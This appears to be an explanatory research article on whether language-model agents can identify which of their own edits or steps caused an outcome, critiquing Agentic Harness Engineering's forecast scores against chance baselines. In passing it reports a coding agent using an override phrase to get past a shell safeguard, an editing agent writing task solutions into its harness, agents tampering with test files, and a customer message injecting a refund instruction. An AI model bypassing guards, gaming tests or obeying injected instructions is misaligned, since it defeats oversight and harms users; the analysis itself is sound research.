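# Self-attribution in language-model agents: can an agent tell which of its actions caused an outcome?

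## What an agent is asked to identify, and what counts as chance

In research on language-model agents, self-attribution is an agent's claim about which of its own edits, steps or tasks caused an outcome. An agent is a language model that acts through tools in repeated steps, together with the software that runs it. At each step, the model reasons about what it has observed, takes an action such as running a command, and receives the result. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes this as a loop of observation, reasoning, action and reflection. A run's trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions and what it observed after each.

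The harness is the editable software around a fixed model, meaning its prompts, tools, memory, checks and control code. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) also includes permission levels and points at which a human must approve an action. Because a harness is mostly text and code, a language model can rewrite it, which makes self-improvement loops possible. In the common pattern that *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes, a model proposes edits to the harness, the system runs the edited agent on a set of tasks, and the loop keeps the variants that help. Qi and colleagues argue that such efforts lack direction without reliable diagnosis of failures.

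### One failed task, three questions

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a date-parsing bug in a software project. It reads the code, changes a function, writes a short script to check the result, sees the script succeed and declares the task finished. The project's tests then fail. When a developer asks why, the agent answers that it relied on its own script and never ran the project's tests. It adds "run the project's own tests before finishing" to its standing instructions and tries again, this time successfully.

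The story contains three separate causal questions. The first is which step caused the failure. It could have been the bad change to the function, the weak script or the decision to stop. The second is which edit caused the change in score. The new instruction may have caused it, or the agent may simply have written a better function the second time. The third is which other tasks the new instruction will fix or break. A fix is a task that starts to succeed after an edit, and a regression is a task that stops succeeding. Running a slow test suite, for example, could cause a regression by using up the time limit on a task that the agent used to finish.

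Of the three, crediting an edit has the most direct method, since one can run the agent with and without the edit. *Evo²* (2026), a method for training models that edit harnesses, scores an edit as the new harness's mean task score minus the old one's, on the same tasks and under matched conditions, with repeated runs where available. For one of the two editing roles it trains, it also sets any gain to zero unless the trajectories contain evidence that the added mechanism ran. Under that rule, the new instruction gets no credit for a gain if the agent ignored it on the second attempt. However, if the agent made two edits between the runs, the comparison measures only their combined effect.

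Whenever an agent chooses an edit before testing it, it is forecasting the edit's effects, even if it doesn't state a forecast. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes strong models that edit a harness without rerunning the agent. Their edits are valid and look reasonable, but the models cannot tell whether an edit raises the success rate, and some edits lower it.

### Why a forecast is the better test

An agent explaining a failure already knows how the run ended, so it can look through dozens of steps and pick one that makes a good story. Philosophers of science discuss the same problem as prediction versus accommodation, where accommodation means fitting a hypothesis to facts already in hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reviews the positions. Karl Popper objected to theories that their defenders could adjust after the event to explain anything.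 Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober made the statistical argument that a hypothesis built to fit the data may also fit the noise in it. Agent trajectories contain plenty of noise, in the form of clumsy steps that did no harm.

Patrick Maher's thought experiment is the most useful one for agents. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth flip will land heads. Another person predicts all 100 results before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. Both now have the same hypothesis and the same supporting data. But only the second person has given any evidence of a reliable method, and 99 correct predictions are strong evidence, so it seems far wiser to bet on that person.

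Some philosophers deny that it matters whether a hypothesis comes before or after the evidence. John Stuart Mill thought that fulfilled predictions would impress only the "ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance seems stronger only because its author usually had some independent ground for it, and that a lucky guess is no stronger for being made early. This is a serious objection if the question is whether a particular hypothesis is true. But a test of self-attribution is meant to show whether the agent has such grounds, and repeated correct predictions are good evidence that it does.

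Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built this test into a self-improvement loop. The agent lists the tasks it expects each edit to fix or break, and the list is checked against the next round of runs. The agent's predictions were much better than chance for fixes but only modestly better for regressions. However, some tasks are at the edge of an agent's ability and come out differently from run to run, so an agent that lists them as likely fixes will beat random guessing even if its edit does nothing.

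### What it means to be the cause

Most work on these questions starts from a counterfactual definition of cause, in which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would have differed without the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) finds the idea in Hume and describes David Lewis's 1973 theory as its best-known modern form. Lewis added a rule for imagining the action's absence, which is to hold the past fixed until just before the action and let everything afterwards unfold anew. Researchers can apply this rule to an agent by keeping the first steps of a run as they were, changing the next one, and continuing from there.

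Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use the definition to define the decisive step of a failed run. A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps free to adjust. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a looser criterion, under which a step is responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements turns the failure into a success. Trying more replacements can therefore make more steps qualify.

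The definition is known to work poorly when causes combine. Suppose the date-parsing function contains two bugs, and either alone is enough to fail the tests. Correcting only one doesn't prevent the failure, so neither bug counts as the cause. If the failure instead requires two mistakes together, correcting either one prevents it, so each appears to be fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles joint mistakes with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each step contributes over all combinations of the other steps. In an artificial test case with two jointly necessary mistakes, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91, and almost nothing to an irrelevant step.

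Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied simulated customer-service tasks in which success depends on the final state of a database. They searched each failed run for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained one. Most of the failures were omissions, where the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the goal could still be reached. Naagarajan and Streif label the point of giving up as the decisive step in these cases, but state that this is a convention.

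### Why reading the transcript does not settle it

The definition depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which a transcript does not record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labeling a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They cite an earlier catalogue of failures whose creators found that poor verification is also common in successful runs. In the date-parsing example, the transcript shows a weak check followed by a failure. It does not show whether the agent, if it had run the project's failing tests, would have understood them and repaired the function.

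In an example from Shah, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The mistake is the decision to refund, although the tool call is the harmful action and the more obvious one to blame. The call follows mechanically from the decision, so a developer who puts a safeguard only on the call does not correct the faulty decision.

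Researchers often define the decisive step counterfactually, then ask a language model judge to estimate it by reading the trajectory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite AgentLocate, whose creators state that their judge reasons over the log and does not execute the counterfactual. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want counterfactual replay, which means restoring the agent and its environment to an earlier state, changing only the suspected cause, and continuing the run from there.

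Restoring a state exactly is hard because a snapshot can leave out something that affects later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random, then continued from each using a fixed policy and no language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final grades never differed, so the practical effect is unknown.

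### Variation between identical runs

Two runs of the same language-model agent on the same task can differ by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve agent configurations ten times on 500 software-repair tasks, for 60,000 trajectories in all. The best and worst of a configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The variation persisted at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most probable next word, because the hardware and software that run the model introduce small differences. Trajectories often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. A three-point gain after an edit, measured with one run before and one after, may therefore be due to chance.

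Results on individual tasks are even less stable. *WatchPoint* (2026) is a system that gives a web-programming agent extra feedback after a failed first attempt. Because the feedback cannot affect first attempts, comparing two sets of them shows how much results vary by chance. With the same model at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between success and failure. With another model, 104 of 820 did. These rates probably overstate the noise in an isolated task, because tasks within a project build on each other and one early failure can make later tasks fail. Still, someone who had edited the agent between the two sets could have mistaken these flips for dozens of fixes and regressions caused by the edit. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 across three runs from an identical starting state.

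The definition of cause still applies in a weaker form when chance affects the outcome. Lewis proposed that an event then depends on a cause if the event would have been much less probable without it. To test this, an experimenter has to compare a set of runs with a control set. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes ReplayRCA, which compares each changed action with a placebo, a rerun from the same point with the original action left in place. The placebo is needed because a run that succeeds after a change might have succeeded on a second try without it.

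Rerunning can also make a harmless early step appear to matter. When an experimenter lets the agent choose again at that step, the agent also chooses again at every later step, including the one that caused the failure. To avoid this, Shah blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome, since the run can't be recovered after that point.

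### Whose failure is it?

The "self" in self-attribution can mean several things. An agent may explain its failure in the same session, with everything it saw and wrote still in its context. A new session of the same model may instead read the saved record. It has the same training and perhaps the same blind spots, but no memory of the run. Or the explanation may come from another part of the same system, such as a component that edits prompts and never works on the tasks. One system can combine these cases. Lin and colleagues use the same model, GPT-5.4, for three agents: one does the tasks, one analyses the trajectories and one edits the harness. The editor's forecasts are about its own edits, but the failures it studies happened in other sessions.

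*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) makes finer distinctions. In its experiments, a model rates an action that appears in the same turn of the conversation, in one of the model's own previous turns, or under a plain statement of who wrote it. The action can be another model's work, placed so that it looks like the rating model's own. The bias in the title is a tendency to rate an action more favourably when the prompt presents it as one's own, so "self-attribution" here does not refer to a causal claim.

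Many studies of failure attribution test none of these arrangements, because a separate model reads the record. Zhang and colleagues had a judge read logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. GPT-4o was both the main judge and the model behind the agents in the automatically generated systems, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of using the same model for both. Poor scores in such a study show that failure records are hard to diagnose, but they are only indirect evidence about an agent's knowledge of its own failures.

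### Precision, recall and random guessing

Forecasts about tasks need two scores. Precision is the share of predictions that come true, and recall is the share of actual events that the agent predicted. An agent can raise one while lowering the other. If it predicts that an edit will fix every task, its recall is perfect but its precision is low.

To calculate the chance baseline for both, suppose there are N tasks, an edit fixes A of them, and a guesser names P tasks at random. Each named task has a probability A/N of being a real fix, so the guesser can expect P × A/N correct predictions. Dividing by P gives an expected precision of A/N, the share of tasks the edit fixes. Dividing by A gives an expected recall of P/N, the share of tasks the guesser names.

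With 100 tasks, 5 real fixes and 10 predictions, random guessing gets 0.5 predictions right on average, for an expected precision of 5% and an expected recall of 10%. An agent that gets two right has a precision of 20% and a recall of 40%, each four times its baseline. These multiples should not count as two separate successes, because within a single round both equal the number of correct predictions divided by the number expected from guessing. A random guesser also gets at least two right about one time in thirteen, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

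The regression figures from Lin and colleagues follow the same rule. Nine rounds of 89 tasks gave 801 chances for a task to regress. The agent predicted 43 regressions, and 45 occurred. Guessing should therefore give a precision of 45/801, or 5.6%, and a recall of 43/801, or 5.4%, which are the baselines they report. Some of the 45 observed regressions may be noise of the kind that *WatchPoint* measured, which even an agent that understood its edits perfectly could not be expected to foresee.

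For naming a step, the simplest baseline is to pick one uniformly at random, which is right with probability 1/n in a run of n steps. Over a collection of runs, the baseline is the average of 1/n, so short runs affect it most. For one run of 5 steps and one of 50, it is 11%, whereas calculating it from the average length of 27.5 steps would give less than 4%. *StepFinder* (2026), a method for locating failures, includes random choice as a lower bound because it reflects how many steps there are to search.

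The same score can be better or worse than chance, depending on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues report that random guessing finds the right step 19.06% of the time on their automatically generated systems, whose runs have at most 10 steps, and 4.16% of the time on a hand-built system whose runs have up to 130. A judge that found the right step 12% of the time would be worse than guessing on the short runs and almost three times as accurate as guessing on the long ones. Uniform guessing is also a lenient baseline. If the labelled steps cluster at the end of the run, a positional baseline such as "always name the last step" can do far better without reading the run.

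## Agentic Harness Engineering: a coding agent predicts which tasks its edits will fix or break

Lin and colleagues published Agentic Harness Engineering, a forecasting loop for a coding agent, in April 2026. Over ten rounds, the success rate on a benchmark of 89 tasks rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. Compared with random guessing, the agent was about five times as accurate at predicting fixes and about twice as accurate at predicting regressions, the tasks its edits would break. Lin and colleagues conclude that the loop's self-attribution is "reliable for fixes but blind to regressions".

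The comparison overstates the agent's advantage because its random guesser picks from all 89 tasks, including those that already pass every time and so cannot improve. A guesser that avoids those tasks does much better, and the agent's advantage over it is probably closer to twofold than fivefold. Chance differences between runs could also account for many of the fixes and regressions.

### One round of the loop

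The benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, consists of command-line tasks in areas such as software engineering, system administration and scientific computing. Each task runs in an isolated environment with a one-hour limit, and scripted tests determine whether the agent passed.

The loop uses three GPT-5.4 agents. The Code Agent attempts the tasks, the Agent Debugger analyses the trajectories, and the Evolve Agent edits the harness. In a blog post about the project, Lin and colleagues say that this is not a self-evolving system, because one agent makes the improvements and another receives them. The forecasts are still self-attribution, because the Evolve Agent is predicting the effects of its own edits.

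The Code Agent starts with only a short prompt and a single tool for running shell commands, because if the starting harness were already tuned to the benchmark, it would be hard to tell whether a later gain came from the loop. The harness is a folder of files, and the Evolve Agent can change the system prompt, the tools and their descriptions, the long-term memory and several other components. One of these is middleware, which is code that runs between the model and its tools and can, for example, add a warning after a risky command. Version control records every edit so that the loop can undo it.

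Each round has six stages:

1. The Code Agent attempts each of the 89 tasks twice with the current harness.
2. A program cleans up the trajectories, for instance by removing duplicated tool output.
3. From the second round on, the loop compares the previous round's forecasts with the new results and rolls back edits that did not work.
4. The Agent Debugger writes a report on each task and an overview of the whole benchmark.
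5. The Evolve Agent reads these, edits the harness and records its forecasts.
6. The loop saves the new harness for the next round.

The fourth stage reduces about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) of trajectories to an overview of about 10,000 tokens. The Evolve Agent can open the original trajectories, but according to the blog post, it handled roughly 56% of the failed tasks after reading only the Debugger's account of the root cause. A bad forecast may therefore come from a bad diagnosis by the Debugger, and the scores do not distinguish the Debugger's errors from the Evolve Agent's.

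The agent records its forecasts in a file that Lin and colleagues call the change manifest. Each entry describes one edit and the kind of failure it addresses, explains why the agent chose to change that component, and lists the tasks the agent expects the edit to fix and those it might break. Because the agent writes the entry before the next round of runs, it can't fit its explanation to the results.

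The Evolve Agent can write only to the harness folder. It cannot change the tests or the model's settings, so it cannot raise the score by disabling a check or giving the Code Agent a larger reasoning budget. The gains can therefore be attributed to the harness edits as a group, but not to any particular edit.

The loop may not strictly enforce the forecasts. The paper describes an automatic rollback if an edit's predicted fixes do not appear. However, the Evolve Agent's instructions tell it to decide whether to keep, improve or roll back each earlier edit, and the blog post says that rollbacks follow the agent's "holistic review". When the score fell from 75.8% to 73.0% in round 7, the agent kept the two main mechanisms it had added and patched them. The agent seems to treat a failed forecast as evidence to consider when it decides what to do with an edit.

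Rollbacks also complicate the next comparison. The loop removes the rejected edits and adds new ones before it runs the tasks again. If a task then starts to succeed, the cause may be a new edit or the removal of an old one.

### Two forecasts that came true

In one task, mcmc-sampling-stan, the agent must estimate two parameters of a statistical model by drawing many random samples. In a failed run from round 5, the Code Agent killed the sampling script and relied on a different numerical method. Before finishing, it checked that the output files existed, but not that the values in them were accurate enough.

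The Evolve Agent made two edits before round 6. One extended a guard that it had earlier built into the shell tool. After the Code Agent successfully ran a final check, the guard already blocked commands that would delete the files involved, and the edit also protected the scripts that produce those files. In the manifest, the Evolve Agent wrote that the Code Agent tended to reach a good result and then spoil it by rerunning or rewriting the script to tidy up. It named mcmc-sampling-stan as a task it expected the edit to fix.

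The other edit added middleware that warns the Code Agent when it detects any of seven risky patterns, such as replacing the task's official test with a home-made one. The Evolve Agent predicted that this edit would fix six tasks. Lin and colleagues list five of them, and mcmc-sampling-stan is not among those five.

In round 6, the Code Agent tried the sampling script briefly, ran it for the full 100,000 iterations, and then ran a second copy, whose results agreed with the first to three significant figures. The agent passed all six of the task's tests. Both runs of the task also succeeded in each of the next four rounds.

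The forecast was correct, but the guard may not be why the task passed. The guard takes effect only after a successful final check, and the passing run had already diverged from the failed one by then because the agent let the sampling finish. Lin and colleagues match the middleware's warnings to several of the mistakes in the failed run, so the middleware may have fixed the task while the guard's manifest entry got the credit. Correctly forecasting which task will improve doesn't show that the agent knows why.

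Luck could also explain the eight successes in a row. If the Code Agent had a 50% chance of passing this task, that would happen only once in 256 times. But if it normally passed 90% of the time, the failure in round 5 was bad luck, and eight successes would follow 43% of the time without any edit. Lin and colleagues also chose this task as an illustration after seeing the results.

A better example is configure-git-webserver, in which the agent has to set up a website that publishes files from a code repository. In round 7 the Code Agent got the site working, then deleted the page and reset the repository to tidy up. The shell tool's guard detected these commands, but the agent used an override phrase to get past it, and both runs failed. The Evolve Agent then removed the override for such deletions and predicted that the task would succeed. In round 8 the Code Agent tried the same clean-up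 commands, the guard blocked them, and both runs passed.

The trajectories are good evidence of causation because they show the new mechanism stopping the action that had caused the failure. *Evo²* requires this kind of evidence before crediting an edit. But the agent had also listed configure-git-webserver as an expected fix in its manifests for rounds 2, 5 and 6, before the forecast that succeeded. An agent that keeps predicting the same fix while it keeps editing will probably be right eventually.

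### The results over nine rounds

The first round has no earlier forecasts to check, so ten rounds give nine sets of results. The table shows their averages, from the latest version of the paper, alongside the scores Lin and colleagues calculate for random guessing.

| | Agent's precision | Random precision | Agent's recall | Random recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
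| Regressions | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

On average, about a third of the tasks that the agent expected to fix started succeeding, and it had predicted about half of all the tasks that started succeeding. These two rates ranged from near zero to near 100% across rounds. The same rates for regressions stayed below 25% in most rounds.

Lin and colleagues also give the counts for regressions. The agent predicted 43 regressions, of which 5 were correct, and missed 40 of the 45 that occurred among 801 opportunities. Its precision across all rounds combined is 5/43, or 11.6%, slightly below the 11.8% average of the per-round figures.

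The agent may have some ability to foresee regressions, but five correct predictions out of 43 are too few to distinguish a small ability from none. Random guessing would get 43 × 45/801 = 2.4 right on average. In a simple binomial model, where each guess independently has a 5.6% chance of being right, five or more are right about 9% of the time.

We can estimate the counts for fixes from the random baselines. A random precision of 6.5% implies about 52 fixes in 801 opportunities, and a random recall of 10.6% implies about 85 predictions. With a precision of 33.7% and a recall of 51.4%, the agent correctly predicted about 27 or 28 fixes. Random guessing among all 89 tasks would get between five and six right on average, so it cannot explain the result.

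### A guesser that knows which tasks failed

The Evolve Agent has an advantage over that guesser because it sees the results of the last round. A task that passed both runs can't improve, so the agent can rule it out as a fix without understanding what an edit does. A fairer baseline would pick at random from the tasks that failed at least once.

Lin and colleagues do not report this baseline, and calculating it requires some assumptions. If the average score was about 74%, roughly midway between the first score and the best one, then about 46 of the 178 runs in each round failed. Those failures could have come from as few as 23 tasks, if each failed twice, or as many as 46, if each failed once. In an intermediate case, 16 tasks failed twice and 14 failed once, for a total of 30 tasks.

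Suppose also that any increase in a task's number of successes counts as a fix and any decrease counts as a regression. About 52 fixes in nine rounds is about 5.8 per round, so a guesser choosing among 30 candidates would have a precision of about 19%, not 6.5%.

The same correction applies to regressions, since a task that failed both runs cannot regress. It has less effect there because most tasks usually pass. The next table shows the results under all three assumptions. Each ratio is the agent's reported precision divided by the restricted guesser's precision.

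| How the failures are spread | Tasks that could improve | Guesser's precision for fixes | Agent's ratio | Tasks that could get worse | Guesser's precision for regressions | Agent's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in tasks that failed twice | 23 | 25% | 1.3 | 66 | 7.6% | 1.6 |
| Mixed | 30 | 19% | 1.7 | 73 | 6.8% | 1.7 |
| All in tasks that failed once | 46 | 13% | 2.7 | 89 | 5.6% | 2.1 |

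The agent's advantage on fixes falls from about five times to between 1.3 and 2.7 times. In the mixed case, a restricted guesser would get about 16 of 85 predictions right, compared with about 27 for the agent. That difference is still large enough to suggest that the agent knows something about what its edits do. In the least favourable case, the guesser would get about 21 right, and the agent's lead could easily be luck.

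The contrast between fixes and regressions also mostly disappears, since both ratios are about 1.7 in the mixed case. The agent looks much better at predicting fixes partly because it has far fewer tasks to choose from when predicting them. It also made more predictions about fixes, which gives more evidence that its advantage there is not luck. For regressions, the restricted guesser would get five or more right about 17% of the time in the mixed case, up from 9%.

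These estimates depend on the definition of a fix. Lin and colleagues compare the forecasts with "observed task-level deltas", but don't say whether a task that goes from passing one run to passing both counts as fixed. If a task had to fail both runs first to count as fixed, the mixed case would leave only 16 candidates. The guesser's precision would then be about 36%, slightly higher than the agent's. But the agent would also get no credit for half-passing tasks that it correctly expected to improve. Publishing each task's results for each round would resolve this.

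An even better guesser would look for tasks that are close to passing. The Evolve Agent's instructions encourage this by describing tasks with one success and one failure as the most valuable. This is sensible for improving the harness, but such tasks also improve easily by chance, whatever the edit.

### What two runs per task can show

In their blog post, Lin and colleagues say that they began running each task twice because of noise from the model, the software environment and other sources. When one run succeeds and the other fails, the agent can also look for the point where they diverged. Two runs are too few, however, to tell whether a task's success rate has changed.

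If an edit has no effect on a task that the Code Agent passes half the time, the agent's two attempts in any round have a 25% chance of producing no successes, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. The probability of the same number in two consecutive rounds is 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375. The remaining 0.625 divides equally between increases and decreases, so the task appears to improve 31% of the time and to get worse 31% of the time. Even a task that the agent passes 90% of the time appears to get worse in about 16% of rounds.

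The problem is greater for a task that has just failed twice. If its true success rate is 50%, it has a 75% chance of doing better in the next round even if the agent's edit has no effect. An agent that diagnoses the two failures and predicts that its edit will fix the task will therefore usually appear to be right. If it saves a lesson in its long-term memory, the lesson may describe a mistake that never occurred.

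Noise can hide real effects too. Suppose an edit raises a task's success rate from 50% to 80%. With two runs before the edit and two after, the number of successes rises only 56% of the time and falls 11% of the time, so an agent that correctly predicted the improvement would often be marked wrong.

Much of the record could be noise. Sixteen tasks with a 50% success rate would produce an average of five apparent fixes and five apparent regressions per round even if the edits had no effect. The loop averaged about 5.8 fixes and 5 regressions per round. Lin and colleagues don't report how many tasks were this uncertain, so sixteen is only an illustration. But about 12% of tasks changed outcome in each round, close to the share that flipped between equivalent first attempts in *WatchPoint*, where nothing relevant had changed. That comparison is loose, because *WatchPoint* used a different benchmark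 and one run per task.

If many of the 45 regressions were noise, "blind to regressions" is too harsh a description of the agent. The simplest way to check would be a placebo round, in which the Code Agent repeats all the tasks with an unchanged harness, but Lin and colleagues don't report one. Subtracting the placebo's fixes and regressions from those of an ordinary round would show how many the edits caused.

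The overall gain has a similar weakness. The score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, which is 13 more successes in 178 runs (from 124 to 137). The higher score comes from round 8, the best of the ten, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. There was also only one ten-round campaign, so we can't know how much the results of another would differ.

New runs with the finished harness are better evidence of its value. On the same 89 tasks, it raised the scores of models from three other families by 5.1 to 10.1 percentage points. It raised GPT-5.4's score by 2.3 points at both a lower and a higher reasoning setting than the original. Lin and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to time and step limits that suit the original setting. A lucky score in round 8 would also help explain them. All five scores rose, so the harness very probably helps on these tasks. On SWE-bench Verified,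 a separate set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, the score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks, but the agent used 12% fewer tokens.

### Edits that predict the same fixes

The Evolve Agent usually makes several edits in a round, and the Code Agent then runs with all of them. *Raven* (September 2026), which presents a system for combining harnesses, notes that a candidate harness may change several things, "while the measured task score reflects all of them together". The manifest avoids this problem only if the Evolve Agent predicts different fixes for different edits.

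Before round 5, the agent made two edits to stop the Code Agent from spoiling finished work. It added rules to the prompt and tool description, including one to leave files alone once they have passed a final check. It also built the original version of the guard, which enforces that rule in the shell tool. In the manifest, the agent predicted the same four fixes for both edits. One of the four tasks, path-tracing, started to succeed in the next round. The manifest would look the same whether the rules alone fixed path-tracing, the guard alone fixed it, or the task needed both.

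Lin and colleagues say the guard was the important part for path-tracing, because the failed run had deleted a required output file. This is plausible, since the guard is designed to block exactly that command. But their argument rests on reading the trajectory, and the forecast adds no evidence for it. Testing it would require running the task several times with each edit alone, with both and with neither.

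The edits before round 8 were easier to tell apart. The agent expected stricter blocking in the shell tool to fix configure-git-webserver and a similar task, git-multibranch, and more prominent warnings from the middleware to fix a different group of tasks. These separate lists allow the two edits to be compared, but the Code Agent ran with both, so either could have affected the other's tasks.

Running every combination of edits would soon become impractical, because five edits have 32 combinations and each would need enough runs to overcome the noise. One could instead test only the pairs of edits that the agent predicts will fix the same tasks, or delay one edit from each pair until the next round. Either would slow the loop but make the manifest much more informative.

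A correct forecast can also come from an edit that is useless on other tasks. In an early version of the loop, which used only 30 difficult tasks, the Evolve Agent put solutions to particular tasks into the harness. According to the blog post, these included a shortcut for calculating Fibonacci numbers and a complete workflow for Caffe, a machine-learning program. An agent that writes a task's solution into the harness can confidently predict that the task will succeed. The edit does cause the success, but the correct forecast is little evidence of whether the agent can foresee the effects of general changes.

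This early version made no lasting progress. The number of successful tasks moved between 16 and 20 over ten rounds, with a fix rate of 6.7% and a regression rate of 7.7%. Lin and colleagues then expanded the set to all 89 tasks, which reduced the problem. The instructions in the final version also forbid solutions aimed at particular tasks.

Even so, the agent studies failures on the same 89 tasks that are used to check its forecasts. *Code as Agent Harness* recommends treating a harness edit like a change to safety-critical software, with a regression suite of tasks the editing agent has not seen and causal evidence for why the edit helped. A separate suite would be particularly useful for catching regressions, because an edit could break a kind of task not among the 89, and neither the agent's forecast nor the next round would reveal it.

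### Testing the components separately

Lin and colleagues did run a more direct causal test, but on whole components instead of single edits. After the ten rounds, they took one component at a time from the finished harness and added it to the original minimal one. The table gives the success rates.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | Easy (4) | Medium (55) | Hard (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 87.5% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
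| With new memory only | 75.3% | 50.0% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| With new tools only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| With new middleware only | 71.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| With new system prompt only | 67.4% | 75.0% | 78.2% | 46.7% |
| Complete new harness | 77.0% | 100.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

The memory, which contains 12 lessons from earlier failures, produced the largest gain by itself. The new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points. Lin and colleagues explain that its 79 lines of general advice need the other components to be useful.

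The three positive gains (5.6 points for memory, 3.3 for tools and 2.2 for middleware) add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the components interact. They suggest that memory, middleware and the prompt all lead the agent to check its work before finishing, so an agent with all three wastes steps on repeated checks.

The comparison leaves out the system prompt, which is also part of the complete harness. Including the system prompt's loss reduces the expected gain to 8.8 points and the shortfall to 1.5 points, or between one and two tasks. The single-component tests may also be noisier than the rest of the experiment. Every score in those four rows corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which would be certain with one run per task but unlikely with two. The evidence of interaction is therefore weak for the benchmark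 as a whole.

There is more sign of it in the medium tasks. Tested separately, the components gained 3, 5, 2 and 0 tasks there, a total of 10, but the complete harness gained the equivalent of only 5.5. One likely reason is that some components solve the same tasks. If the memory and the new tools can each solve a task, adding their separate gains counts it twice.

The results on hard tasks are harder to interpret. The memory alone scored 63.3%, ten points more than the complete harness, and Lin and colleagues cite this as another case of components interfering with each other. But each of the other three components, tested alone, scored lower than the original harness on hard tasks. Adding the four separate score changes to the original score gives 51.6%, close to the complete harness's actual 53.3%. The other three components may therefore lower scores on hard tasks whether or not the memory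 is present.

Edits that fix the same task are a problem for any agent that forecasts one edit at a time. Suppose the harness already contains a lesson that fixes a task, and the agent adds a tool that would also have fixed it. The tool works as intended, but the next round shows no fix because the task was already passing. If the agent instead adds both in the same round, it can predict the fix for each edit and be marked right twice, even though removing either one alone would leave the task passing, so neither is the cause by the counterfactual definition.

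Lin and colleagues say that predicting regressions better is the clearest way to improve loops like theirs, and later systems have attempted it. Such a system needs to predict how an edit will affect the current harness, including the other edits made in the same round. Showing that it succeeds requires comparing its predictions with guesses based on the last round's results, and repeating the runs enough times to distinguish tasks that an edit broke from tasks that failed by chance.

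## Later attempts to forecast the effects of an edit

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, from August 2026, applies the forecasting loop of Lin and colleagues to eight programming languages and three models. In each of the 24 combinations, the loop runs for three rounds on 20 bug-fixing tasks, and about 50 more are held out for a final test. The same model attempts the tasks, diagnoses its failures, edits the harness and forecasts the effects of its edits.

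### Contracts that name both fixes and risks

The editing agent writes each forecast as part of a "contract". It cites the failures behind its diagnosis, states their root cause, describes the edit, and lists the tasks that should now pass and the tasks at risk. After the next round, the loop sorts the results under four labels:

- A confirmed fix is a task that the agent expected to pass and that did pass.
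- A missed fix is a task that the agent expected to pass but that still failed.
- An anticipated regression is one that the agent listed as a risk.
- An unattributed regression is one that was not on the list.

The loop also gives a verdict on the round's edits as a group. The labels don't count false alarms, so an agent that listed every passing task as at risk would never have an unattributed regression.

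The paper prints one contract in full, from Claude Haiku 4.5 working on C++. In the first round, 18 of the 20 tasks failed. In 16 of those, the agent had edited the project's test files as well as its source code. These edits conflicted with the grader's own hidden changes to the same test files, so no tests ran and even a correct repair scored zero. The editing agent added an instruction to leave test files alone, predicted that 16 tasks would pass and named two as at risk. The score rose from 10% to 62.5%.

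The loop recorded one confirmed fix, four missed fixes, no unattributed regressions and a verdict of "confirmed". The researchers call this the typical case, in which the direction is right but most individual predictions are wrong. But these labels cover only five of the 16 predictions. The score rose by the equivalent of about ten tasks, and only two of the failing tasks were not on the agent's list, so at least eight of the named tasks must have improved. That is a hit rate of at least one in two, compared with one in five according to the labels.

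Even the higher figure would be weak evidence of the agent's foresight. The agent named 16 of the 18 failing tasks, and more than half of the failing tasks improved, so picking 16 of them at random would have done about as well. The two tasks at risk may have been the only two that were passing.

The paper gives no chance baseline and no totals for the four labels across languages or models, so it can't show whether any model forecasts better than chance or whether some models forecast better than others.

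The evidence that the agents diagnosed the main problem correctly is stronger. Across all 24 combinations, the final harnesses did better than the original ones on 256 held-out tasks. On 81% of those tasks, the agent with the original harness had submitted changes to test files. But this mistake was common and left a clear trace in the grader's records. The researchers also planted an unusual defect, where running the failing test produced an error message that included the fix. The loop never recorded the fix and instead wrote its usual general advice about checking one's work, and the held-out score did not improve.

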